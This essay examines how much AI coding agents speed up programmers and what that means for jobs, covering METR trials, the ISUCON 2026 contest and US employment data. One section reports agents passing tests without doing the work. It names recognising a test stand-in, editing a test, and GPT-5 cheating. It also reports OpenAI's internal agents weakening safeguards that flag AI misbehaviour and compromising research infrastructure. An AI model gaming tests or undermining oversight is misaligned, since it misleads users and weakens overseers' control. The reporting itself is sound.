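METR's follow-up trial probably underestimated how much AI speeds developers up. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back tasks they were unwilling to do without it. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial missed some of the best evidence for a speed-up. METR decided to change the trial's design.

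One alternative is to give everybody AI and vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight working hours to speed up a model-training script, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

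Everyone in this pilot had the same task, so nobody could hold one back. But the pilot measures only the gain from a newer model, not the gain from using AI at all. The task also resembles those in AtCoder's Heuristic division, because people can time the script at any moment to see whether it has improved. People whose goals are harder to measure may gain less.

METR also studied an entire company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drawing on internal information that few outsiders see. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,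 so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

The speed-up can be that small even though AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, because programmers do much besides writing code. If writing code takes 30% of an engineer's time and an agent makes it ten times as fast, the work takes 70% + 3% = 73% of the original time, so the engineer is only 1.37 times as fast. Even if the agent wrote all the code instantly, the speed-up would be just 1.43. OpenAI makes the same point in its September report, warning that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort.

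Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" a piece of work if it did most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate covers more than code and weights work by human working time, which is more informative than counting lines of code, but Claude supplied some of the ratings.

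### ISUCON 2026

ISUCON is a Japanese contest that falls between AtCoder and a job. Each team receives a slow web service and has eight hours to make it as fast as possible. Like AtCoder, it has a score and a deadline, but as in a job, teams deal with a large existing program, several servers and facts that appear nowhere in the instructions. The organisers placed no limits on AI in 2026. *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* (whywaita, 2026), a review published in November by one of the problem's writers, explains how that decision shaped the problem.

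People practising for ISUCON on past problems reported that their agents could beat the winning scores in a very short time, and the organisers believed them. The organisers worried that ISUCON would become a contest over who could spend the most on agents. They discussed banning agents but thought a ban would be practically impossible to enforce. They also felt that ISUCON should allow any method and that the fastest team should win.

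So they designed a problem that an agent couldn't solve just by reading the code. The service was a photo-sharing network with users in Asia, Europe and America. It ran on four servers that the teams could change, plus a router that the organisers controlled. All regions shared one database in Asia, and the router added a 100-millisecond delay to traffic between regions.

The delay affected the score because the benchmark program's simulated users invited fewer friends when they had to wait. A user who got past the day's posting step within 0.25 seconds invited two friends. At one second the average was 1.5, and at two seconds or more it was zero. If a European user's request needs three database queries in Asia, one after another, the delays alone add up to 0.3 seconds. Rewriting the queries to run faster on the database server can't bring that below 0.25 seconds, so the team has to move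 the data closer to the user.

The organisers expected good teams to realise early that they should split the data by region, and the best teams to eventually keep it in memory on each region's own servers. An agent without this information could spend hours speeding up the wrong part of the program. According to whywaita, agents go in the wrong direction when users don't give them the right information, and people still had to find the bottleneck and decide what to do about it.

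More clues were outside the source code. Some simulated users attacked the service with repeated logins or huge fake image files, and teams had to read the server logs to decide whom to block. The stored history was too large to fit in memory, which teams could see only on the servers.

The organisers also left out a classic ISUCON fault, the N+1 problem. A program with this fault fetches a list with one query and then runs another query for every item on it. A list of 20 photos takes 21 queries, which add 2.1 seconds of delay when they run between regions. Agents have seen the fault so often that they fix it almost at once, and it would no longer have tested anyone's skill.

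The contest drew 856 teams with 1,596 members, and 410 of the teams had only one member. During the eight hours, 662 teams completed at least one benchmark run, for a total of 37,568 runs, or about 57 per team. An engineer rarely gets 57 precise scores in a day, which is one way ISUCON remains easier than a job.

Agents seem to have written some of the 118 questions teams sent to the organisers. Those questions gave times in two time zones, quoted the rules, listed what the team promised not to do and ended by saying the team would not act without permission. One team sent three in about eight minutes. The questions were well organised and easy to answer. The organisers had a bot to draft replies, but people still had to decide on each one. whywaita suggests the organisers may need an agent to sort the questions in future.

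whywaita's account explains what the organisers intended, and doesn't compare teams that guided their agents closely with teams that left them alone. It is still good evidence about which skills have lost value. The people who know this contest best no longer think that making code faster is enough of a challenge for a day.

### Passing the test without doing the work

A coding agent can pass a test in ways its user didn't want. Suppose the engineer with the double-charging checkout gives an agent the slow stand-in for the payment company and one test, which places an order and checks that there is exactly one charge. A proper repair will pass, but so will a program that recognises the stand-in and never repeats a request to it, yet still charges real customers twice. The agent could also change the test to accept two charges.

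A less obvious failure would be for the agent to switch off repeated requests. The test passes, and customers are no longer charged twice, but the shop loses an order whenever a message goes missing. This may not be deliberate cheating. The agent found the simplest change that passed the test, which didn't cover lost messages.

Training can encourage such shortcuts, because a model gets the same reward for passing tests however it passes them. METR used AI to help review GPT-5's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

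Even occasional cheating matters when a company uses many agents. If agents cheat on 1% of their tasks, a team that runs 500 tasks a day has to find about five false successes each day.

Contests largely avoid this problem. AtCoder keeps its tests on its own server, where contestants can neither read nor change them, and it decides the final Heuristic ranking with new inputs. OpenAI's system could get full marks in the Algorithm division only by writing programs that worked.

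A company can hide some tests from its agents too, and probably should. But AtCoder can write good hidden tests because the problem statement already specifies what every program must do. A company can't write a hidden test for a requirement that nobody there has thought of yet, such as what should happen when a customer's first card is declined.

Agents can also do damage outside the task they were given. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In the AtCoder contest, by contrast, the worst consequence of a bad submission was a five-minute penalty.

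### How fast the gaps are closing

All these failures could be temporary. An agent that completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% in October might do nearly all of them by the end of 2027. Claude's share of Anthropic's research work rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. When ISUCON's organisers first discussed the 2026 problem, over a year before the contest, they saw coding agents as a convenient new tool. By the time of the contest, agents had made their old problems too easy.

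METR's trend is just as steep. A working week is about eight times Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, or roughly three doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that increase would take 11 months, close to the time between the AXRP interview and METR's November update. The comparison is imperfect because METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in between.

OpenAI's figures also allow a rough projection. On two-to-four-hour tasks, agents had 0.30 successes for every failure in March and 0.85 in October, which is 2.85 times as many. If that ratio grows by the same factor over the next seven months, agents will complete about 71% of these tasks in May 2027. The same calculation gives 66% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. That would change how people work a lot, but an engineer would still have to find and redo the roughly three tasks in ten that agents failed.

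Agents may take much longer to become highly reliable. Naam argues that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI's researchers may have been delegating harder tasks as the agents improved. Still, the 80% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon to a company that wants to stop checking an agent's work.

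Progress on judgement is harder to project because the measurements are new. METR's tests of it date from November, and there is no earlier score to compare them with. Epoch's results go back a little further. When one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate his own job the previous February, AI failed every task, but he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. By October, the best models met about two-thirds of Epoch's criteria on a broader set of tasks, and Epoch had begun to use AI for the basic charts that its staff previously made.

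## Whether human programmers are obsolete

Below its headline about OpenAI's victory, Understanding AI added that human programmers "aren't obsolete — at least not yet". People can call programmers obsolete in at least four senses:

- Outperformed in contests: no human can reliably beat the best AI systems at competitive programming.
- Replaceable on single tasks: AI can do a particular job, such as fixing one bug, well enough that nobody needs to ask a programmer.
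- Not worth employing: companies can get the software they want without paying programmers.
- Not needed to take responsibility: no programmer has to decide whether software is fit to use, or answer for it when it fails.

AI very probably now outperforms even the best humans in programming contests. When delegated single tasks, OpenAI's agents complete most of some kinds and few of others. Neither fact settles whether programmers are worth employing or whether a programmer must be responsible for the software.

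Some apparent disagreements disappear once it is clear whether people mean contests or programming in general. In early 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's o3 model ranked 175th among the world's competitive programmers, that an internal model ranked about 50th, and that OpenAI might reach first place by the end of the year. He was talking about contests, though his forecast is easily shortened to a claim that the world's best programmer would be an AI. He also said that OpenAI still had a lot of research to do before it had a coding agent. Even for contests, his forecast was slightly too optimistic, since OpenAI first won at AtCoder in July 2026.

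After the 2026 finals, users on X called on others to admit that AI now programs better than any human. AI could outperform every human in contests and companies could still need programmers. In *The data does not show mass unemployment*, the computer scientist Lemire (2026) points out that the United States had more software developers relative to its population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to about $148,000.

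Jeremy Scheff's "My obituary for programming", which Willison quotes on his weblog, is about the loss of puzzle-solving in programming jobs. "You got paid to work on tricky little logic puzzles," Scheff writes, and the trickier ones paid more. Those puzzles are the part of the job most like AtCoder. Employment figures can't measure their loss, because a programmer can lose them to an agent and still have a job that consists more of reviewing.

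The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, and web developers are in the highest group. As TechInformed explains, the ranking shows where AI can help with or complete more of an occupation's tasks, not which jobs will disappear.

### From a contest win to a workforce

The claim that the finals made programmers obsolete in every sense needs an argument like this:

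1. The AtCoder finals measure programming ability.
2. OpenAI's system beat all the human finalists.
3. Therefore the system is the best programmer in the world.
4. Therefore employers will not need human programmers.

The system beat the finalists at writing short programs for fully specified problems, which is only part of programming. The win doesn't show that the system is the best programmer overall, because the AI models that do best on contest problems don't always do best on the other parts.

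Even if the system were the best programmer in every respect, it would not follow that other programmers would lose their jobs. Gennady Korotkevich has long been among the best contest programmers in the world, and no company dismissed its other programmers because of him. But he could do only one job at a time, while a company can run thousands of copies of an AI system, so a very good system competes with far more people than he did. How many of them it displaces depends on what the copies cost and how much they can do without help.

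Most paid programming is much easier than AtCoder's problems, so an AI system that would finish last in the Tokyo contest could still put many programmers out of work if it were cheap and reliable at ordinary jobs. The contest result is therefore weak evidence about employment in either direction.

Understanding AI expects humans to keep losing programming contests because today's models find elegant solutions much faster than people do and future models will be better, but it does not accept that human programmers are obsolete. Its reasons about contests don't apply directly to jobs. In the newsletter's earlier reporting on coding agents, a user named Muller compared Anthropic's Claude Code to "a particularly reckless and nutty junior-level engineer", but believed it had made him dramatically more productive. A company using a tool like that needs somebody more careful to check its work.

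In the same Understanding AI article, a manager of 20 programmers at a non-profit estimated that coding agents had helped them more than double their output in a year, measured in pull requests. Pull requests are a weak measure of output, because a team can split the same work into more of them. But if the team's output really did double, the non-profit could get its old output from ten programmers or keep all 20 and get twice as much, depending on how much more software it wants.

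### How cheaper code affects demand

A company might have 100 programmers who each cost $150,000 and finish ten projects a year. A project costs $15,000, and customers buy 1,000 of them a year. AI then doubles each programmer's output to 20 projects a year. If the AI is free and the company passes the saving on to customers, a project costs $7,500. The company needs one programmer for every 20 projects it can sell a year at that price.

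The elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. In a simple model where ε stays constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε.

| Elasticity ε | Projects sold per year | Programmers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2,828 | 141 |

The AI is equally good in all three cases, so whether the company cuts 29 jobs or adds 41 depends only on how much more software its customers want when the price falls.

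A realistic AI cost makes job losses more likely because it keeps the price from falling as far. If AI adds $1,500 to the cost of each project, the price falls only to $9,000. With an elasticity of 1, customers then buy 1,667 projects and the company needs 83 programmers. Demand would need an elasticity of about 1.36 for the company to keep all 100.

Some AI bills are much larger than that. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. A company that really paid that much per programmer would need each one to become five times as productive to keep the price of a project at $15,000.

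Crane and Soto (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, write in *AI and Coder Employment* that nobody can tell in advance whether demand for code is elastic enough to create jobs. They think this is more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to adapt and develop new products. A shop that gets cheaper checkout software this year won't necessarily want a second checkout, but cheap software may let somebody start a business that would have been too expensive before. Employment could therefore fall at first and recover later.

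Bank tellers are a well-known precedent. Cash machines took over much of their work, yet the number of tellers in the United States stayed roughly flat from about 1980. Each branch needed fewer tellers and so cost less to run. These savings, along with changes in regulation, encouraged banks to open more branches. Crane and Soto calculate that there would have been far more tellers if they had kept their share of bank employment, but growth elsewhere in banking hid this effect. The number of tellers fell later, when customers moved to online banking and banks closed branches.

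That later decline shows a limit of the model, which assumes that every project needs some human work, just as every new branch needed some tellers. If AI could do whole projects alone, the company would need no programmers, however many projects it sold.

### Employment since ChatGPT

US programmers have not lost their jobs en masse, but their numbers are growing much more slowly than before. Crane and Soto tracked "coders", meaning people in occupations where programming is an important skill, who make up about 3.7% of US employment. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and by about 1% a year afterwards. In the industries where coders make up the largest share of workers, growth stopped.

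AI is not the only possible cause. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which made it more expensive for software companies to borrow and expand. Many of them had also hired heavily during the pandemic, when people spent more time and money online, and needed fewer staff once shops and offices reopened.

To separate these causes from AI, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if coders had kept a constant share of the jobs in each industry. If an industry with 1,000 workers, 400 of them coders, loses 10% of its jobs in a general slump, about 360 coders should remain. If only 340 remain, something has affected coders in particular, and AI might explain the further loss of 20 jobs.

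By this measure, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT than the earlier pattern predicts. Over three years this adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer jobs, since 5.8 million × 0.97³ is about 5.3 million. Most of these are jobs that companies never created, and many of the people who would have filled them found other work, perhaps in management or other roles that now use programming skills. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs.

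Over-hiring still explains part of the slowdown. Total employment in coder-heavy industries is about where it would be if pre-pandemic growth had continued, which fits the idea that they hired too fast and then returned to trend. But over-hiring doesn't explain why employment of coders fell relative to other occupations in the same industries. Higher interest rates don't explain this either, unless they made companies cut programmers before anyone else.

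A tax change might have done that. From 2022, US companies had to spread the deduction for research costs, which usually include developers' salaries, over several years. Crane and Soto note this possibility and find that their result also holds in industries with few coders, where the change should have mattered less. But about half of their estimates lose statistical significance when they make the group of coders somewhat larger or smaller. Coders had also been falling behind their colleagues by about 1% a year before ChatGPT appeared.

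The gap widened most from the middle of 2024, after companies had seen the models improve, which is consistent with AI being a cause. Even if it was, companies may have hired less because they expected AI to be useful, not because it already was. If they expected too much, some of the hiring could come back.

The United States had 1,717,800 software developers in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 10% more by 2035, compared with about 3% growth across all occupations (*Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*). Its previous forecast, for 2024 to 2034, was 15.8% growth (Bureau of Labor Statistics, July 2026).

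This forecast can't settle whether AI will make programmers not worth employing, because it assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) explains that the agency projects past relationships forward, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before.

### Young programmers

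The evidence of harm is strongest for people starting their careers. Economists at Stanford have used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of people their age in less exposed ones. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

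Only about half of the 19% is an actual decline. Young people's employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones, so the ratio of the first to the second changed by a factor of 0.89 / 1.10, or roughly 0.81. The fall came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs.

The Stanford figure of 19% covers many occupations besides programming, so it isn't an estimate of what happened to young programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the divergence when they leave out technology companies and computer occupations, which means a slump in the tech industry can't explain all of it.

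The first version of the study started an argument about what caused the decline. Google economists blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reports, while other critics pointed to over-hiring in tech. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the decline began before companies had the technology. If so, something else must have started it.

In reply, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, argued that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately. Their August update adds that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. But it also reports that the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, that some differences in trend appeared before generative AI came into wide use, and that national surveys give smaller estimates than the payroll data. They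 call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

Other studies have also reached different conclusions. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews several. In one, Chandar, a member of the Stanford team, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in government survey data. In another, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at companies that adopted AI, compared with companies that did not, mostly because adopters hired juniors more slowly. Comparing the two groups helps separate the effect of AI from that of higher interest rates, which affect both, but adopters may have differed in other ways.

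In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) studied US job advertisements, counting a vacancy as junior if it asked for at most three years of experience. In the 12 months after ChatGPT's release, junior software vacancies fell by about 15% relative to senior ones. There was no similar fall in mechanical engineering, where AI could do much less of the work. Employers also began asking for more experience under the same job titles, so graduates could no longer qualify for some jobs advertised as "entry-level".

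The speed of that change is a reason to doubt that AI caused all of it. It appeared almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had had time to reorganise their work around it, whereas Crane and Soto's gap opened mainly in 2024. Technology companies were also laying people off in late 2022 and 2023, which left many experienced programmers looking for work. Westby and colleagues cite earlier research showing that employers ask for more when applicants are plentiful. The comparison with mechanical engineering can't rule out this explanation, because mechanical engineers hadn't had the same boom and bust.

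Interest rates and over-hiring probably account for much of the early fall in junior hiring, and AI has probably become more important since. Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026) cites a report by the investment firm SignalFire that entry-level hiring at 12 large technology companies has fallen about 65% since 2019. Unemployment among new graduates in general has also risen, by 1.6 percentage points in three years to 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

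Companies may regret hiring so few juniors, because today's juniors are the only source of senior engineers ten years from now. Any one company can avoid the cost of training juniors by hiring people trained elsewhere, but that stops working if every company does it. A company that expects AI to do senior work within that time has even less reason to train juniors.

### The rebound in job postings

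Advertisements for software jobs have recovered somewhat since early 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that US software postings rose by almost 15% between late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings overall fell by 7%. Software postings were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level.

The starting point was low mostly because software job postings fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023. Pallás (2026) stresses in *Good Night, and Good Luck* that postings peaked before ChatGPT existed. He looked at the data because he kept reading on X that AI would replace software engineers within six months. He notes that some of those posts come from people X pays for engagement, and others from companies whose valuations rise when AI looks more powerful.

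Anthropic launched Claude Code in the same month that the recovery began, and Indeed's researchers think the coincidence is hard to ignore. It would fit elastic demand, in which cheaper code leads companies to start more projects and hire more people. But the timing is no better evidence that Claude Code caused the recovery than it was that ChatGPT caused the earlier fall.

Employers want more programmers than they did a year ago, but mostly experienced ones. Senior roles account for 71% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title account for 37%, with some postings in both groups. In early 2026, 69.3% of all software postings were for senior positions, the highest share of any occupation, compared with about 14% across the whole job market, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026).

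Many computer science graduates have responded by concentrating on AI skills, according to the Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026). This may help less than they hope, because in the job advertisements that Westby and colleagues studied, the remaining junior vacancies more often listed problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but not specialised AI skills. Employers may want different skills now, but the recent growth in jobs with AI in the title is part of a rebound that has mostly benefited senior workers.

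All these figures predate the 2026 finals. The payroll and postings data end in June, a month before the contest and before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. They can show that earlier models did not make programmers unemployable, but not how employers will respond to the models companies use now.

### What "yet" depends on

Some people think better models won't make much difference to employment. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe software work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, executing the plan and delivering the result. They argue that AI compresses only the middle layer, and that better capabilities alone won't be enough to automate the outer two.

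Willison (2026) quotes a list of three bottlenecks: deciding and specifying what to build, verifying the result and being accountable for it, and the deep human understanding needed for both. He adds that AI already helps him with deciding and verifying, and that his value now depends on how deeply he understands the problems and the agents' solutions.

How much this protects programmers depends partly on how much of their work is coding. The BLS describes developers' duties as analysing users' needs and designing, maintaining and documenting systems, and does not consider writing code their primary responsibility. Crane and Soto think official descriptions like this understate the coding. Most developers appear to write code themselves, judging by how they describe their duties in government surveys. An agent that takes over the coding may therefore take over more of the job than the BLS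 description suggests.

Narayanan and Kapoor also believe there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI reaches some threshold of capability. That is too strong if the evidence is past employment, because data from before a threshold can't show what happens after it. Their argument about the outer layers is better, but it combines things that people do because AI can't do them well with things that people do because somebody has to be in charge. The checkout that sometimes charged customers twice has examples of both:

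| Work on the checkout fault | Why a person does it now |
|---|---|
| Reading 14 vague complaints and finding the common cause | Ability |
| Working out which other programs a repair might break | Ability |
| Persuading another team to change its service this week | Ability, and the team's trust |
| Deciding which customers get refunds | Authority over the company's money |
| Releasing the repair although it may be incomplete | Responsibility for the risk |
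| Answering to a regulator or a court | Law |

AI could take over the work that depends only on ability. That includes deep understanding, although Narayanan and Kapoor call it human. An engineer who has worked on a codebase for years knows it well and remembers why a strange piece of code is there. An agent that kept reliable records of every change, complaint and meeting might eventually know it better. Today's agents often lack such knowledge because nobody wrote it down, so acquiring it could take them a while, but it doesn't require a person.

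Verification is similar. People check agents' work because agents still make mistakes and sometimes pass tests without doing what the user wanted. If an agent's mistakes became rarer than a good engineer's, a human check would add cost but little safety, and could even introduce errors. The need for people in all these tasks may therefore be temporary.

Trust depends partly on ability. A team that refuses an agent's changes today because agents have broken its service may accept them after a year without trouble. Trust usually lags behind ability because people need to see a long record before they rely on an agent, especially where failures are rare but serious.

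Deciding what to build requires both predictions and choices about goals. An AI system might predict better than any manager which features customers will pay for, but it can't settle how much profit the company should give up to treat customers generously, because that depends on what the owners want. The owners could let an AI system decide, but they might not want to give it that authority, however clever it became.

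Responsibility and law don't depend on ability. A customer can sue the shop and a regulator can fine it, but a model has no money to pay and no job to lose. A legislature could change the rules, and companies could move some of the risk by contract. An AI developer could promise to pay for damage its agents cause, for example, or an insurer could agree to cover it. The shop would then have less need for a person to take the blame, though another company would have accepted the cost.

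This doesn't guarantee that the responsible person will be a programmer. The law already holds companies responsible for software that their directors can't read. Directors employ engineers partly to tell them whether the software is safe. If an AI system gave better advice, a director could rely on it in the same way and remain just as liable. Programmers are needed to take responsibility only as long as understanding the code helps a person judge the risk.

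Taking responsibility for software may also require far fewer people than programming does now. One structural engineer can sign off on a building that hundreds of people built. If one software engineer could take responsibility for work that now requires ten, and companies wanted no more software than they do today, the United States would need about 172,000 developers instead of 1.7 million.
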